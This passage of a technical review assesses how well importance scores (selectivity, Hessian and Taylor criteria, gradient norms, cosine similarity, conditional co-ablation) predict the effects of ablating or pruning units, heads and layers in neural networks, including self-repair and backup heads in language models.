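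In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. Mutual information, which also detects units that carry information about several classes, predicted the damage no better. Morcos and colleagues ablated units by setting their activations to zero because, in their networks, replacing activations with their means did more damage.

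Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing a unit can barely change average accuracy but greatly reduce accuracy on single classes. They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognise 365 kinds of scene, then removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each caused a drop of over 10 points in some class when removed.

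A unit's selectivity was a good predictor of the largest accuracy drop that removing it caused in any one class. For overall accuracy, Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier result that removing more selective units tends to do less damage. The largest of 365 drops will look big partly by chance, so they also removed random directions in the layer's activations, which caused smaller maximum drops than removing units did. They also trained a classifier on units' selectivity for each class in three networks, then used it to predict which class would be damaged most by removing a unit from two other networks. It was right 38% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing.

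Later studies complicated both results. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed 10% or 25% of the filters in single layers of VGG-19, a larger classifier, and found that accuracy on some classes improved. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the weak link for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when many units were missing. The difference may arise because other units can compensate for the loss of a single one. The paper also cites work by Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

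Leavitt and Morcos then changed class selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss that penalised it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks didn't need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does matter in the first epochs. These experiments concern what a network needs to learn, so they don't contradict the finding that removing a selective unit from a trained network can badly reduce its accuracy on one class.

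The best single predictor in Zhou and colleagues' comparison was the L1 norm of a unit's weights (the sum of their absolute values), which is a simpler measure than selectivity. It predicted both the overall drop and the largest drop in a single class, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be why it works well for pruning. The result is surprising because rescaling a ReLU neuron can change its activation and the L1 norm of its incoming weights without changing the network's output. The units in a trained AlexNet are apparently similar enough in scale for the norm to be informative.

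## Pruning experiments

Pruning tests importance scores in practice. An engineer ranks a network's components by a score, deletes the lowest-ranked ones, often retrains the smaller network, and then measures how much the loss or accuracy has changed. If performance has barely changed, the deleted set was dispensable, at least for the data and metric in the test.

The result of a pruning experiment is weak evidence about any one component's score. Suppose someone ranks 100 filters and deletes the lowest 20. Reordering the filters within those 20, or within the other 80, would produce the same network, so the experiment can't detect ranking errors within either group. If an important filter is among the 20, the total damage may reveal that the ranking was wrong, but not which filter was misranked. Retraining can hide even the damage, because the remaining weights may learn to compensate for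 the missing filter.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Early pruning methods deleted the smallest weights. LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, replaced size with an estimate of how much the training error would rise. Once training has converged, the gradient is close to zero, so the main term left in the Taylor expansion is the curvature. They kept only the diagonal of the Hessian, which gives each weight wₖ the score

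sₖ = ½ hₖₖ wₖ²

where hₖₖ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 scores 0.2, and a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 scores 0.5, so the larger weight goes first.

Leaving out the off-diagonal entries does no harm when only one weight changes. They matter when several weights go together, or when the remaining weights adjust to the loss. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, included the adjustment in a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, whose score is

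sₖ = wₖ² / (2[H⁻¹]ₖₖ)

This score estimates how much removing a weight raises the error after the other weights have moved to their best new values. Suppose two weights, each with a value of 1 and a curvature of 1, respond to nearly the same input, and the off-diagonal Hessian entry between them is 0.9. A third weight has a value of 0.8 and a curvature of 0.5, and is independent of both.

| Weight | Optimal Brain Damage | Optimal Brain Surgeon |
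| --- | --- | --- |
| Either of the pair | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| The independent weight | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Optimal Brain Damage deletes the independent weight, while Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one of the pair because the other can be adjusted to make up for most of the loss. Hassibi and Stork report that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. In this example, though, its scores correctly predict the immediate damage and are wrong only about the damage that remains after the other weights are adjusted.

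Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, applied Optimal Brain Damage to whole filters in ResNet-18. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.901 with the measured ranking, but it pruned the network badly without retraining. They computed the correlation from squared scores, while the pruning method uses signed scores. Some second derivatives are negative in deep networks, so a filter with a score of −3 counts as important in the correlation but is among the first to be removed in pruning.

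### Taylor criteria for filters

Second derivatives take a lot of computation, so *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), an earlier paper by Molchanov, used only the first-order term. It scores each filter by the absolute value of the gradient times the filter's output, which estimates how much the loss would change if that output were set to zero. It then normalises the scores so that they can be compared across layers.

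The 2019 method estimates the squared change in loss and doesn't need that step. It places a gate, a multiplier fixed at 1, on each filter's output and squares the gradient with respect to the gate. The best position for the gate was after batch normalisation, a layer that standardises each filter's output, multiplies it by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. With E as the loss, the score is then

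(γ ∂E/∂γ + β ∂E/∂β)²

In ResNet-18, moving the gate to just before the normalisation lowered the importance score's correlation with the measured effect of removal from 0.955 to 0.275 for the first convolution in each block. This is likely because normalisation cancels small changes in scale, so the gradient at the gate is close to zero even for filters whose removal would damage the network.

Molchanov and colleagues also zeroed filters one at a time in three larger classifiers, using a few thousand images. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and the measured effects across all layers tested.

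| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | DenseNet-201 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 Taylor score | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| 2016 Taylor score | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |
| Size of weights (L2 norm) | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |
| Batch normalisation scale | 0.807 | 0.257 | 0.597 |

The 2016 score works in VGG11, a plain stack of layers, but not in the other two networks, which have connections that skip layers. It fails there partly because its values are hard to compare across layers. Within single layers of ResNet-101, its average correlation was 0.586, about twice the overall figure. The 2019 score was slightly less accurate within layers than overall, averaging 0.870 in ResNet-101 and 0.849 in DenseNet-201. The weight-size results suggest that the L1 norm's success in AlexNet doesn't extend to every design.

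Molchanov and colleagues used the 2019 score to remove 30% of ResNet-101's parameters. After fine-tuning, the network's error was 22.65%, compared with 22.63% before pruning. The correlations are much better evidence for the score, because fine-tuning may have repaired some of the damage.

### Attention heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) deleted attention heads from trained transformers without retraining them. They zeroed each of the 96 encoder heads in an English–French translation model, one at a time. Only eight deletions significantly changed the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, and four of those improved it.

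To delete many heads at once, they ranked them by

I_h = E|A_h · ∂L/∂A_h|

where A_h is the output of head h, L is the loss and E is the average over inputs. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model, and 40% from the language model BERT, with no noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. The attention from the decoder to the encoder was the most fragile part: keeping only the best head in its last layer cost 13.56 BLEU points out of 36.05.

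Deleting heads in order of this score worked better than deleting them in order of their measured single effects. But the two rankings used different metrics. The measured effects were changes in BLEU or accuracy, and in the translation encoder most of them were too small to distinguish from noise. The score used the loss, which can change even when the model's answer doesn't. A head's effect can also change once other heads are gone. The result therefore doesn't show that the score predicts the effects of single deletions well, and Michel and colleagues didn't report a correlation between the score and those effects.

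They describe their score as equivalent to the 2016 Taylor criterion. A month later, Molchanov and colleagues published the poor results for that criterion on ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201, so the criterion's success at pruning heads doesn't guarantee accurate scores in other networks.

### Weight-gradient norms and training seeds

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested a cruder score in tiny transformers that reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model has 20 components, with four heads and one MLP in each of its four layers. The score is the norm of the gradient of the weights that produce a component's output, divided by the square root of the number of those weights. Ye measured the effect of disabling a component as the drop in accuracy under mean ablation, on lists longer than those in training.

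| Task | Models | Mean Spearman correlation | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal | 9 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.82 |
| Sorting | 10 | 0.27 | −0.18 to 0.64 |

The models for each task differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random elements of training. An earlier version of the paper, titled *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, gave means of 0.73 and 0.32. Zero ablation gave similar results to mean ablation, so the choice between them doesn't explain the low correlation on sorting.

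For sorting, a study of one model could have reported anything from a fairly good score to a useless one. An uninformative score could easily produce the correlation of −0.18, since correlations between random rankings of 20 items have a standard deviation of about 0.23. Ye instead interprets it as a sign that the gradient predicts the opposite of the truth.

Ye calls a component a Hidden Hero if it ranks at least six places lower by gradient than by measured effect, and a Gradient Bloat if it ranks at least six places higher. The next table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when Ye removed the two most extreme components of each kind.

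| Task | Hidden Heroes | Gradient Bloats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal | 36.4 | 10.1 |
| Sorting | 13.9 | 25.4 |

The earlier version reported a 32-point loss from removing Hidden Heroes, but that figure came from one selected seed. The new averages are more reliable, though the losses still vary widely, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points for Hidden Heroes on reversal.

On sorting, removing the Bloats did more damage, even though each seems unimportant on its own. Performance fell by 3.1 points on average when one Bloat was removed and by 43.8 when all were removed together. Ye says the joint drop is 14 times what the individual results predict, but this overstates the discrepancy because it compares the joint drop with the average drop for one Bloat rather than the sum for all of them.

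These results don't test attribution patching, because a weight-gradient norm leaves out the change that an ablation makes. On the sorting task, the norm averaged 0.172 for heads in the second layer and 0.052 for heads in the last, so early heads would tend to rank high regardless of their effect. Ye groups Michel and colleagues' score with gradient magnitude, although it multiplies the gradient by the head's output. Ye expects gradients to do even worse in large language models, which the experiments didn't include.

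### Layers of large language models

Deleting whole layers makes a language model faster on ordinary hardware. A common score for choosing which layers to delete is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, averaged over tokens. Computing it takes one forward pass per text. The score is based on the assumption that a layer matters little if it barely changes the direction of the residual stream.

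A layer that turns the residual stream only slightly can still be important. If the stream has length 100 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 5, the layer's score is only about 0.001, but a later layer may amplify that vector twentyfold. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that for any dataset of distinct inputs, a transformer can be built that drops from 100% accuracy to zero when its lowest-scoring layer is removed. In the trained model OLMo, layer 16 scored very low, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

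They removed each of the 28 middle layers from three models and compared the damage with the score. The strength of the correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. They also report that the score gave the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. A random order of 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4% of cases, so the score was hardly better than chance on this measure, although exact rank is a strict test.

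The study then pruned a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B without retraining, recomputing every score after each removal. The table gives the mean accuracy on eight benchmarks, first for models pruned separately for each benchmark and then for one model pruned for all eight. The times are averages over four other datasets for the same amount of pruning.

| Ranking | Separate models | One model | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
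| Nothing removed | 70.0% | 70.0% | — |
| Measured loss of accuracy | 67.5% | 65.0% | 4.6 hours |
| Cosine similarity | 59.5% | 60.1% | 9 minutes |
| Taylor score | 52.4% | 56.1% | 10.4 hours |
| Measured rise in perplexity | 54.9% | 47.1% | 4.6 hours |

Measuring the effect on accuracy clearly worked best, but measuring the effect on perplexity worked worse than cosine similarity. Both measurements require removing each layer, so the difference comes from the metric. The choice of data also mattered. When Hinostroza and colleagues measured accuracy on C4, a collection of web text, the pruned model averaged only 50.2% on the benchmarks. The time for the Taylor score is surprising, because in principle the score needs only one forward and one backward pass per text. The time may reflect the implementation more than the method.

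Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, found an even larger effect of the metric. They removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. When they chose the layers by measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, the pruned models scored between 24% and 28% on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. The scores were 67.1% and 68.4% when they instead chose layers by the similarity of their input and output.

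*From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) reports that scores based on weight size, Taylor estimates or perplexity often underestimate the importance of the first and last layers, so practical methods usually keep the first four and last two regardless of score. *Prune&Comp* (2025) describes the same rule for a Taylor score and explains that removing those layers severely damages performance. Good pruning results may therefore depend on a rule that protects important layers the score rates too low.

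### Scores that go out of date

A ranking of layers computed on the intact model can become wrong once a few layers have been removed. *Lightweight and Post-Training Structured Pruning for On-Device Large Lanaguage Models* (2025) compared scoring LLaMA-2-7B's layers once with scoring them again after every removal. Both methods chose the same layers when removing fewer than three. When removing six, scoring once led to almost twice the perplexity of rescoring.

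*Two-Stage Regularization-Based Structured Pruning for LLMs* (2025) learns a weight for each layer and uses it as the score. Removing eight of the same model's 32 layers gave a perplexity of 9.26 with one-time scoring and 7.08 with repeated scoring. One-time scoring tended to choose consecutive layers whose individual removal did little damage.

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) shows that the difference can grow. It includes SLEB, which rescores layers after each removal, and Shortened-LLaMA, which scores them once. The perplexities are for LLaMA-2-7B on Wikipedia text.

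| Layers removed | Repeated scoring (SLEB) | One-time scoring (Shortened-LLaMA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 36.4 |
| 9 | 27.5 | 82.0 |
| 12 | 58.1 | 304.5 |

The two methods may also differ in how they compute the scores, so repeated scoring may not explain the whole gap. But scoring only once is a problem even when the effect of removing each component alone is measured exactly. In ResNet-18, Molchanov and colleagues found that measuring these effects once gave clearly worse pruning than measuring them again after each step.

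Su and colleagues compared such rankings with the best possible choice of layers to remove. They divided four language models into groups of two layers and tested removing every set of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model, which produced about 53,000 pruned models. Removing the four groups with the smallest measured effects gave a perplexity 33% above the best possible in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma-3-4B. Measuring the effects again after each removal found the best set in 13 of 20 cases.

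The top and bottom of an importance ranking may change less than the middle as a model is pruned. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) recomputed scores for the components that survived pruning and compared them with the original scores. The rank correlation was between 0.95 and 0.98 after removing 10% of the model, but only 0.69 to 0.77 after removing 50%. Components in the middle of the ranking moved most. This comparison covers only scores, so it doesn't show how much the measured effects of disabling components changed.

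### Repair and retraining

Even a limited repair can change which layers are best to remove. Su and colleagues replaced each run of consecutive deleted layers with a linear map fitted to reproduce the run's output, then folded the map into the weights of the layer before the run. The table shows the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B with 12 of its 32 layers removed. The intact model's perplexity is 13.7.

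| Layers removed | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Best set without repair, left unrepaired | 84.2 |
| The same set, repaired | 44.1 |
| Block chosen by cosine similarity, repaired | 94.0 |
| Best set with repair | 35.1 |

The best sets of four or more groups were split into separate runs without repair, but formed a single block or a block plus one other run with repair. This is because one map can replace several neighbouring layers together.

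Su and colleagues also devised a score that estimates the damage after repair:

s = Σₜ (gₜ · δₜ)²

δₜ is the error that the repair leaves in the residual stream at token t, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss there. The score requires one forward and one backward pass of the intact model. Its Spearman correlation with the measured loss of repaired blocks ranged from 0.53 to 0.86 across models, compared with −0.21 to 0.36 for cosine similarity. The score ranks only single blocks, which is a disadvantage when many layers are removed. When 12 layers were removed from Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity was 95.9 with the layers chosen by the score and 34.4 with those chosen by a search that repaired and tested each candidate.

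Longer retraining can make the choice of score almost irrelevant. Hinostroza and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models for up to ten epochs and rated them on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. With a quarter of the layers removed, models reached 60.5 when the layers were chosen by measured accuracy and 59.6 when they were chosen by cosine similarity, and removing layers at random was competitive. With half removed, the gaps were larger, at 42.2 for measured accuracy, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random removal. They picked the best epoch using the test data, which probably makes all these figures somewhat too high.

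Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained about 37,000 models to test whether the loss just after pruning predicts accuracy after retraining. If it does, the two should have a strongly negative correlation, with lower loss leading to higher accuracy. In a toy digit classifier, where they could try every set of filters, Kendall correlations were between −0.60 and −0.76 when they removed 20% of the filters in one layer, but only −0.14 when they removed half the filters in each of its three convolutional layers.

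For larger classifiers, Feng and colleagues sampled random sets of filters to remove, with each set containing half the filters in most layers. The correlations were 0.02 for ResNet-56, 0.01 for VGG-19 and 0.19 for ResNet-18. For ResNet-50, the correlations with final accuracy were −0.006 for weight size and 0.046 for a Taylor score. They interpret the first as consistent with magnitude pruning and the second as evidence against Taylor pruning, but neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

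Random sets of this size probably all do severe damage, which leaves little for the loss to predict. The test of a vision transformer is the clearest case. Before retraining, all ten pruned versions had a loss between 6.98 and 7.07, close to the 6.91 (ln 1000) that results from assigning equal probability to each of the 1,000 image classes. They had therefore lost essentially all their ability to classify images, yet 300 epochs of retraining restored their accuracy to 74.1–76.3%. This shows that retraining can hide severe damage, but it is weak evidence about lighter pruning.

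Feng and colleagues found that performance after a fraction of the retraining predicted the final result much better. They accept the immediate loss as a valid criterion for methods that don't retrain.

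## Removing several components together

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two activations, a = 1.0 and b = 0.9. Setting a to zero lowers the output to 0.9, a drop of 0.1, and setting b to zero changes nothing. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0, a drop of 1.0, which is ten times the sum of the two individual drops.

Gradient times activation gives different scores. The output follows a, so the gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b, and the estimated losses are 1.0 and 0. The estimate for a alone is ten times too large, but the two estimates add up to exactly the joint loss. In this example, the sum of the gradient estimates therefore predicts the joint loss better than the sum of the exact losses from single ablation. But both methods treat b as irrelevant, although b alone keeps the output at 0.9 when a is removed.

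The part of the joint loss that the single losses leave out is the interaction between a and b:

I(a, b) = 1.0 − 0.1 − 0 = 0.9

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, split this interaction between the two components. Each component's value is the average loss its removal causes across all possible removal orders.

| Order of removal | Loss from a | Loss from b |
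| --- | --- | --- |
| a first | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| b first | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The Shapley values add up to the joint loss, and they show that b matters. However, 0.55 is a poor prediction of what happens when only a is removed, so Shapley values measure something different from single ablation. Computing them exactly also takes far too many runs, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Even a rough estimate from 100 random orders takes 14,400 runs per prompt.

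### Self-repair in language models

In the example, b takes over because the output is a maximum. Language models have no such explicit rule, but when a component is ablated, later ones often offset part of the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, using 1,209 prompts for facts such as which sport a person plays.

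For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of ablating it. They used resample ablation, taking the replacement activations from 15 other prompts in the same set. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes information that later layers use.

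To find out why, they remeasured the direct effects of all later layers after each ablation. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than before. When they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, layer 20 compensated for part of the lost contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

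Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. The ablated layer's direct effect best predicted the size of the response at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response to ablating that layer came from the MLP layers, while attention contributed more after ablations of earlier layers. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout.

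Whole layers are large components, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens from the training data of the Pythia models. They define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

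Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the removed head's contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token was not clearly related to the effect of ablation on that token.

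Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the final normalisation layer, which scales up what remains when an ablation shrinks the residual stream. If the layer divides the stream by S before the ablation and by S′ after it, the correct token's logit changes as follows:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the head's direct effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

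They estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because they counted negative percentages as zero, so noise alone could produce a positive average. Their discussion also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair rather than of the direct effect.

In a second mechanism, neurons in late MLP layers partly cancel a head's output, so they have less to cancel when the head is removed. A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron with the largest response offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair of one head on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, some adding to the repair and others reducing it,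 so the largest positive responses alone can add up to more than the total repair.

Attention heads can also compensate for an ablation through copy suppression, which Rushing and Nanda describe, drawing on earlier work by McDougall and colleagues. A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of a token that earlier components already predict. If an ablation removes that prediction, the head suppresses the token less. This explains part of the backup behaviour on the IOI task.

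Rushing and Nanda also propose a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Many heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it may also write a signal that it is done. Ablating that head would remove the signal, so a later head would do the job instead. When they fed GPT-2's backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy the name, which supports the hypothesis. But induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have such replacements.

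### Finding the backups of a known set

IOI is the best task for testing whether a score can find backup components, because Wang and colleagues identified eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) first measured how far the effects of ablating these heads depart from additivity. The intact model's logit difference on the paper's prompts is 2.57, and the table shows how much of it each ablation removes.

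| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. Within each group the losses are close to additive, so removing either group on its own would not have revealed the extra damage. Removing the backups does 0.30 in damage when the name movers are in place and 1.02 when they have already been removed. The losses from removing random sets of the same size were roughly additive.

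Conditional co-ablation uses this change in effect as a score. The analyst supplies a primary set S, here the three name movers. The method then measures the effect of ablating each remaining head c twice, with S in place and with S removed:

score(c) = E(c with S removed) − E(c with S in place)

E measures the size of the effect on all the logits, without using the right answer. It is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero, because it doesn't affect the probabilities. If the output is a single number, E can be the squared effect instead. In the opening example with a as the primary, the squared effect of b grows from 0 to 0.81, so b scores 0.81. A component that never affects the output scores 0.

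Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and 96 prompts. The next table shows how well different scores separated the eight backups from the other 133 candidate heads, measured by ROC-AUC (0.5 is chance). The last column uses the score with the name movers removed minus the score with them in place.

| Score | Intact network | Name movers removed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact single ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
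| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

In the intact network, exact ablation did worse than both gradient scores, so a more accurate estimate of single effects wouldn't have helped. Scoring heads only after removing the name movers worked better, but it still mixed the backups with heads that are important in both conditions. Subtracting each head's score in the intact network mostly fixed this.

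The gradient scores worked almost as well as exact ablation once Gong and colleagues took the difference between the two conditions. This matters for screening because exact conditional co-ablation takes 284 forward passes per prompt (two for each of the 141 candidates, plus two shared ones), while attribution patching in both conditions takes two forward and two backward passes. The exact method took only six seconds on one GPU for GPT-2 small, and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

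Despite an AUC of 0.941, the ranking placed some backups well down the list. The top eight heads included four of the eight backups, and the top 20 included six. GradDrop on the intact network put none in its top eight. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised the AUC to 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top 20, although the two rankings didn't differ significantly. Subtraction favours heads that already have large effects, because E is based on squares. When an effect grows from 1.0 to 1.1, its square grows by 0.21, more than the 0.16 for an effect that grows from 0 to 0.4. Division becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

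The results also depend on the replacement value. With mean ablation, exact single ablation reached 0.753 and the conditional score reached 0.974, so the figure of 0.603 partly reflects the use of zero ablation. Location also explains some of the signal, since all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers alone, the conditional score reached 0.909 and single ablation reached 0.691.

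### Choosing the primary set

The conditional score depends heavily on what the analyst removes first.

| Heads removed first | ROC-AUC for the backups |
| --- | --- |
| Three name movers | 0.941 |
| The name mover with the largest effect | 0.94 |
| Name movers and four unrelated heads | 0.74 |
| Heads that steer the name movers away from "John" | 0.688 |
| Random sets that do similar damage | 0.426 |
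| Induction heads | 0.359 |

One correct head was enough, but adding unrelated heads made the ranking steadily worse. Sets with the wrong heads gave poor results even when Gong and colleagues matched them to the name movers in depth, damage and effect on the whole output distribution. The matched sets had an average AUC of about 0.40.

Self-repair makes it harder to find the right primary set. When the three name movers are removed one at a time, the losses add up to only 0.30, or 12% of the logit difference, because the backups compensate. Direct contribution is more informative, since the three heads together add 2.52 to the logit difference. Gong and colleagues found exactly these three heads without any ablation by looking for heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy what they attend to, then taking the three with the largest direct contributions. But these criteria require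 knowing how the model does the task, which is often what researchers want to find out.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair. They removed the name movers and held other heads at their outputs from the intact model, which prevented those heads from responding. Holding the eight known backups fixed reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57, and holding the conditional score's top eight fixed reduced it by 0.90. Random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average. But GradDrop's top eight, which included no known backup, lowered it by 1.36, so a large drop in this test doesn't show that a head is a backup.

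Another test removed different sets of heads along with the name movers and compared the effects. With the conditional score's top eight heads removed, the logit difference on a prompt was on average 0.99 away from its value with the known backups removed. With random heads removed, it was 1.24 away. The selected heads were thus only moderately better than random ones on this measure, though Gong and colleagues call the match close. The match was better for the whole output distribution, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random ones.

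The evidence from other circuits and models is weaker. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the conditional score's rank correlation with measured repair averaged 0.12. In eight other language models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads and ten more heads chosen using each score, then divided the damage by the damage when the ten extra heads were chosen at random. The ratio averaged 6.70 for the conditional score, 6.86 for GradDrop on the intact network and 4.20 for single ablation. One model, with a ratio of about 22 for both of the first two scores, dominates these averages. Removing any head that does damage when removed also raises the ratio, whether or not that head is a backup. The strong evidence is therefore limited to the 0.941 result, which comes from eight heads on one task in one small model.

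### Why an intact network can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the intact network. Their example has a primary component, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. In simplified form, the output is

output = q + (1 − q) · b

where q is 1 while the primary is in place and 0 once it is removed. Both b and n have an activation of 1, and n doesn't appear in the formula.

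| Measurement | Backup b | Irrelevant n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient with the primary in place | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removal with the primary in place | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removal after the primary | 1 | 0 |

Any score computed from the first three rows must give b and n the same value, however accurate it is.

The proof shows that such networks exist, but it applies fully only to a perfectly dormant backup, and real backups are not perfectly dormant. The eight IOI backups, for example, have small effects of their own in the intact model, which may be why the gradient scores did somewhat better than chance.

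The proof also covers only scores that use information about each component separately. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers. This ranking reached an AUC of 0.93 without removing anything, but it required knowing which heads were the name movers.

Interactions between pairs of components can also reveal a backup. In the formula above, the mixed second derivative is −1 for q and b but 0 for q and n. The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which don't enter the error formula for single patches, would therefore distinguish b from n. They wouldn't help in the opening example, where every second derivative of the maximum is zero at 1.0 and 0.9.

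A second theorem shows that when S is removed, the change in a component's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of S. For three primaries there are seven such terms: one with each primary, one with each pair and one with all three. The two measurements of conditional co-ablation give the sum but not the separate terms. Using only the interactions with single primaries gave an AUC of 0.927 but needed 567 runs instead of 283, not counting the intact run. In IOI, the interactions with single primaries apparently contain most of the useful information.

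### Reserve or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "backup" components, which seem to repair the damage from an ablation, were already working against the ablated component rather than switching on when it failed. On their account, the ablation removes the signal these components oppose, so their opposition disappears without any change in how they work.

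Weakening the primary gradually can distinguish a response that starts at a threshold from one that is always present. In the opening example, b makes no difference until a falls below 0.9, and its contribution grows only after that. If a later component instead opposes a by adding −0.7 times a to the output, its contribution changes as soon as a does, and halving a halves that contribution.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether a statement was true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The experiments set these core neurons to

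a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the statement itself. The dose λ is 1 in the intact model. At λ = 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 its activation equals its activation on the partner statement.

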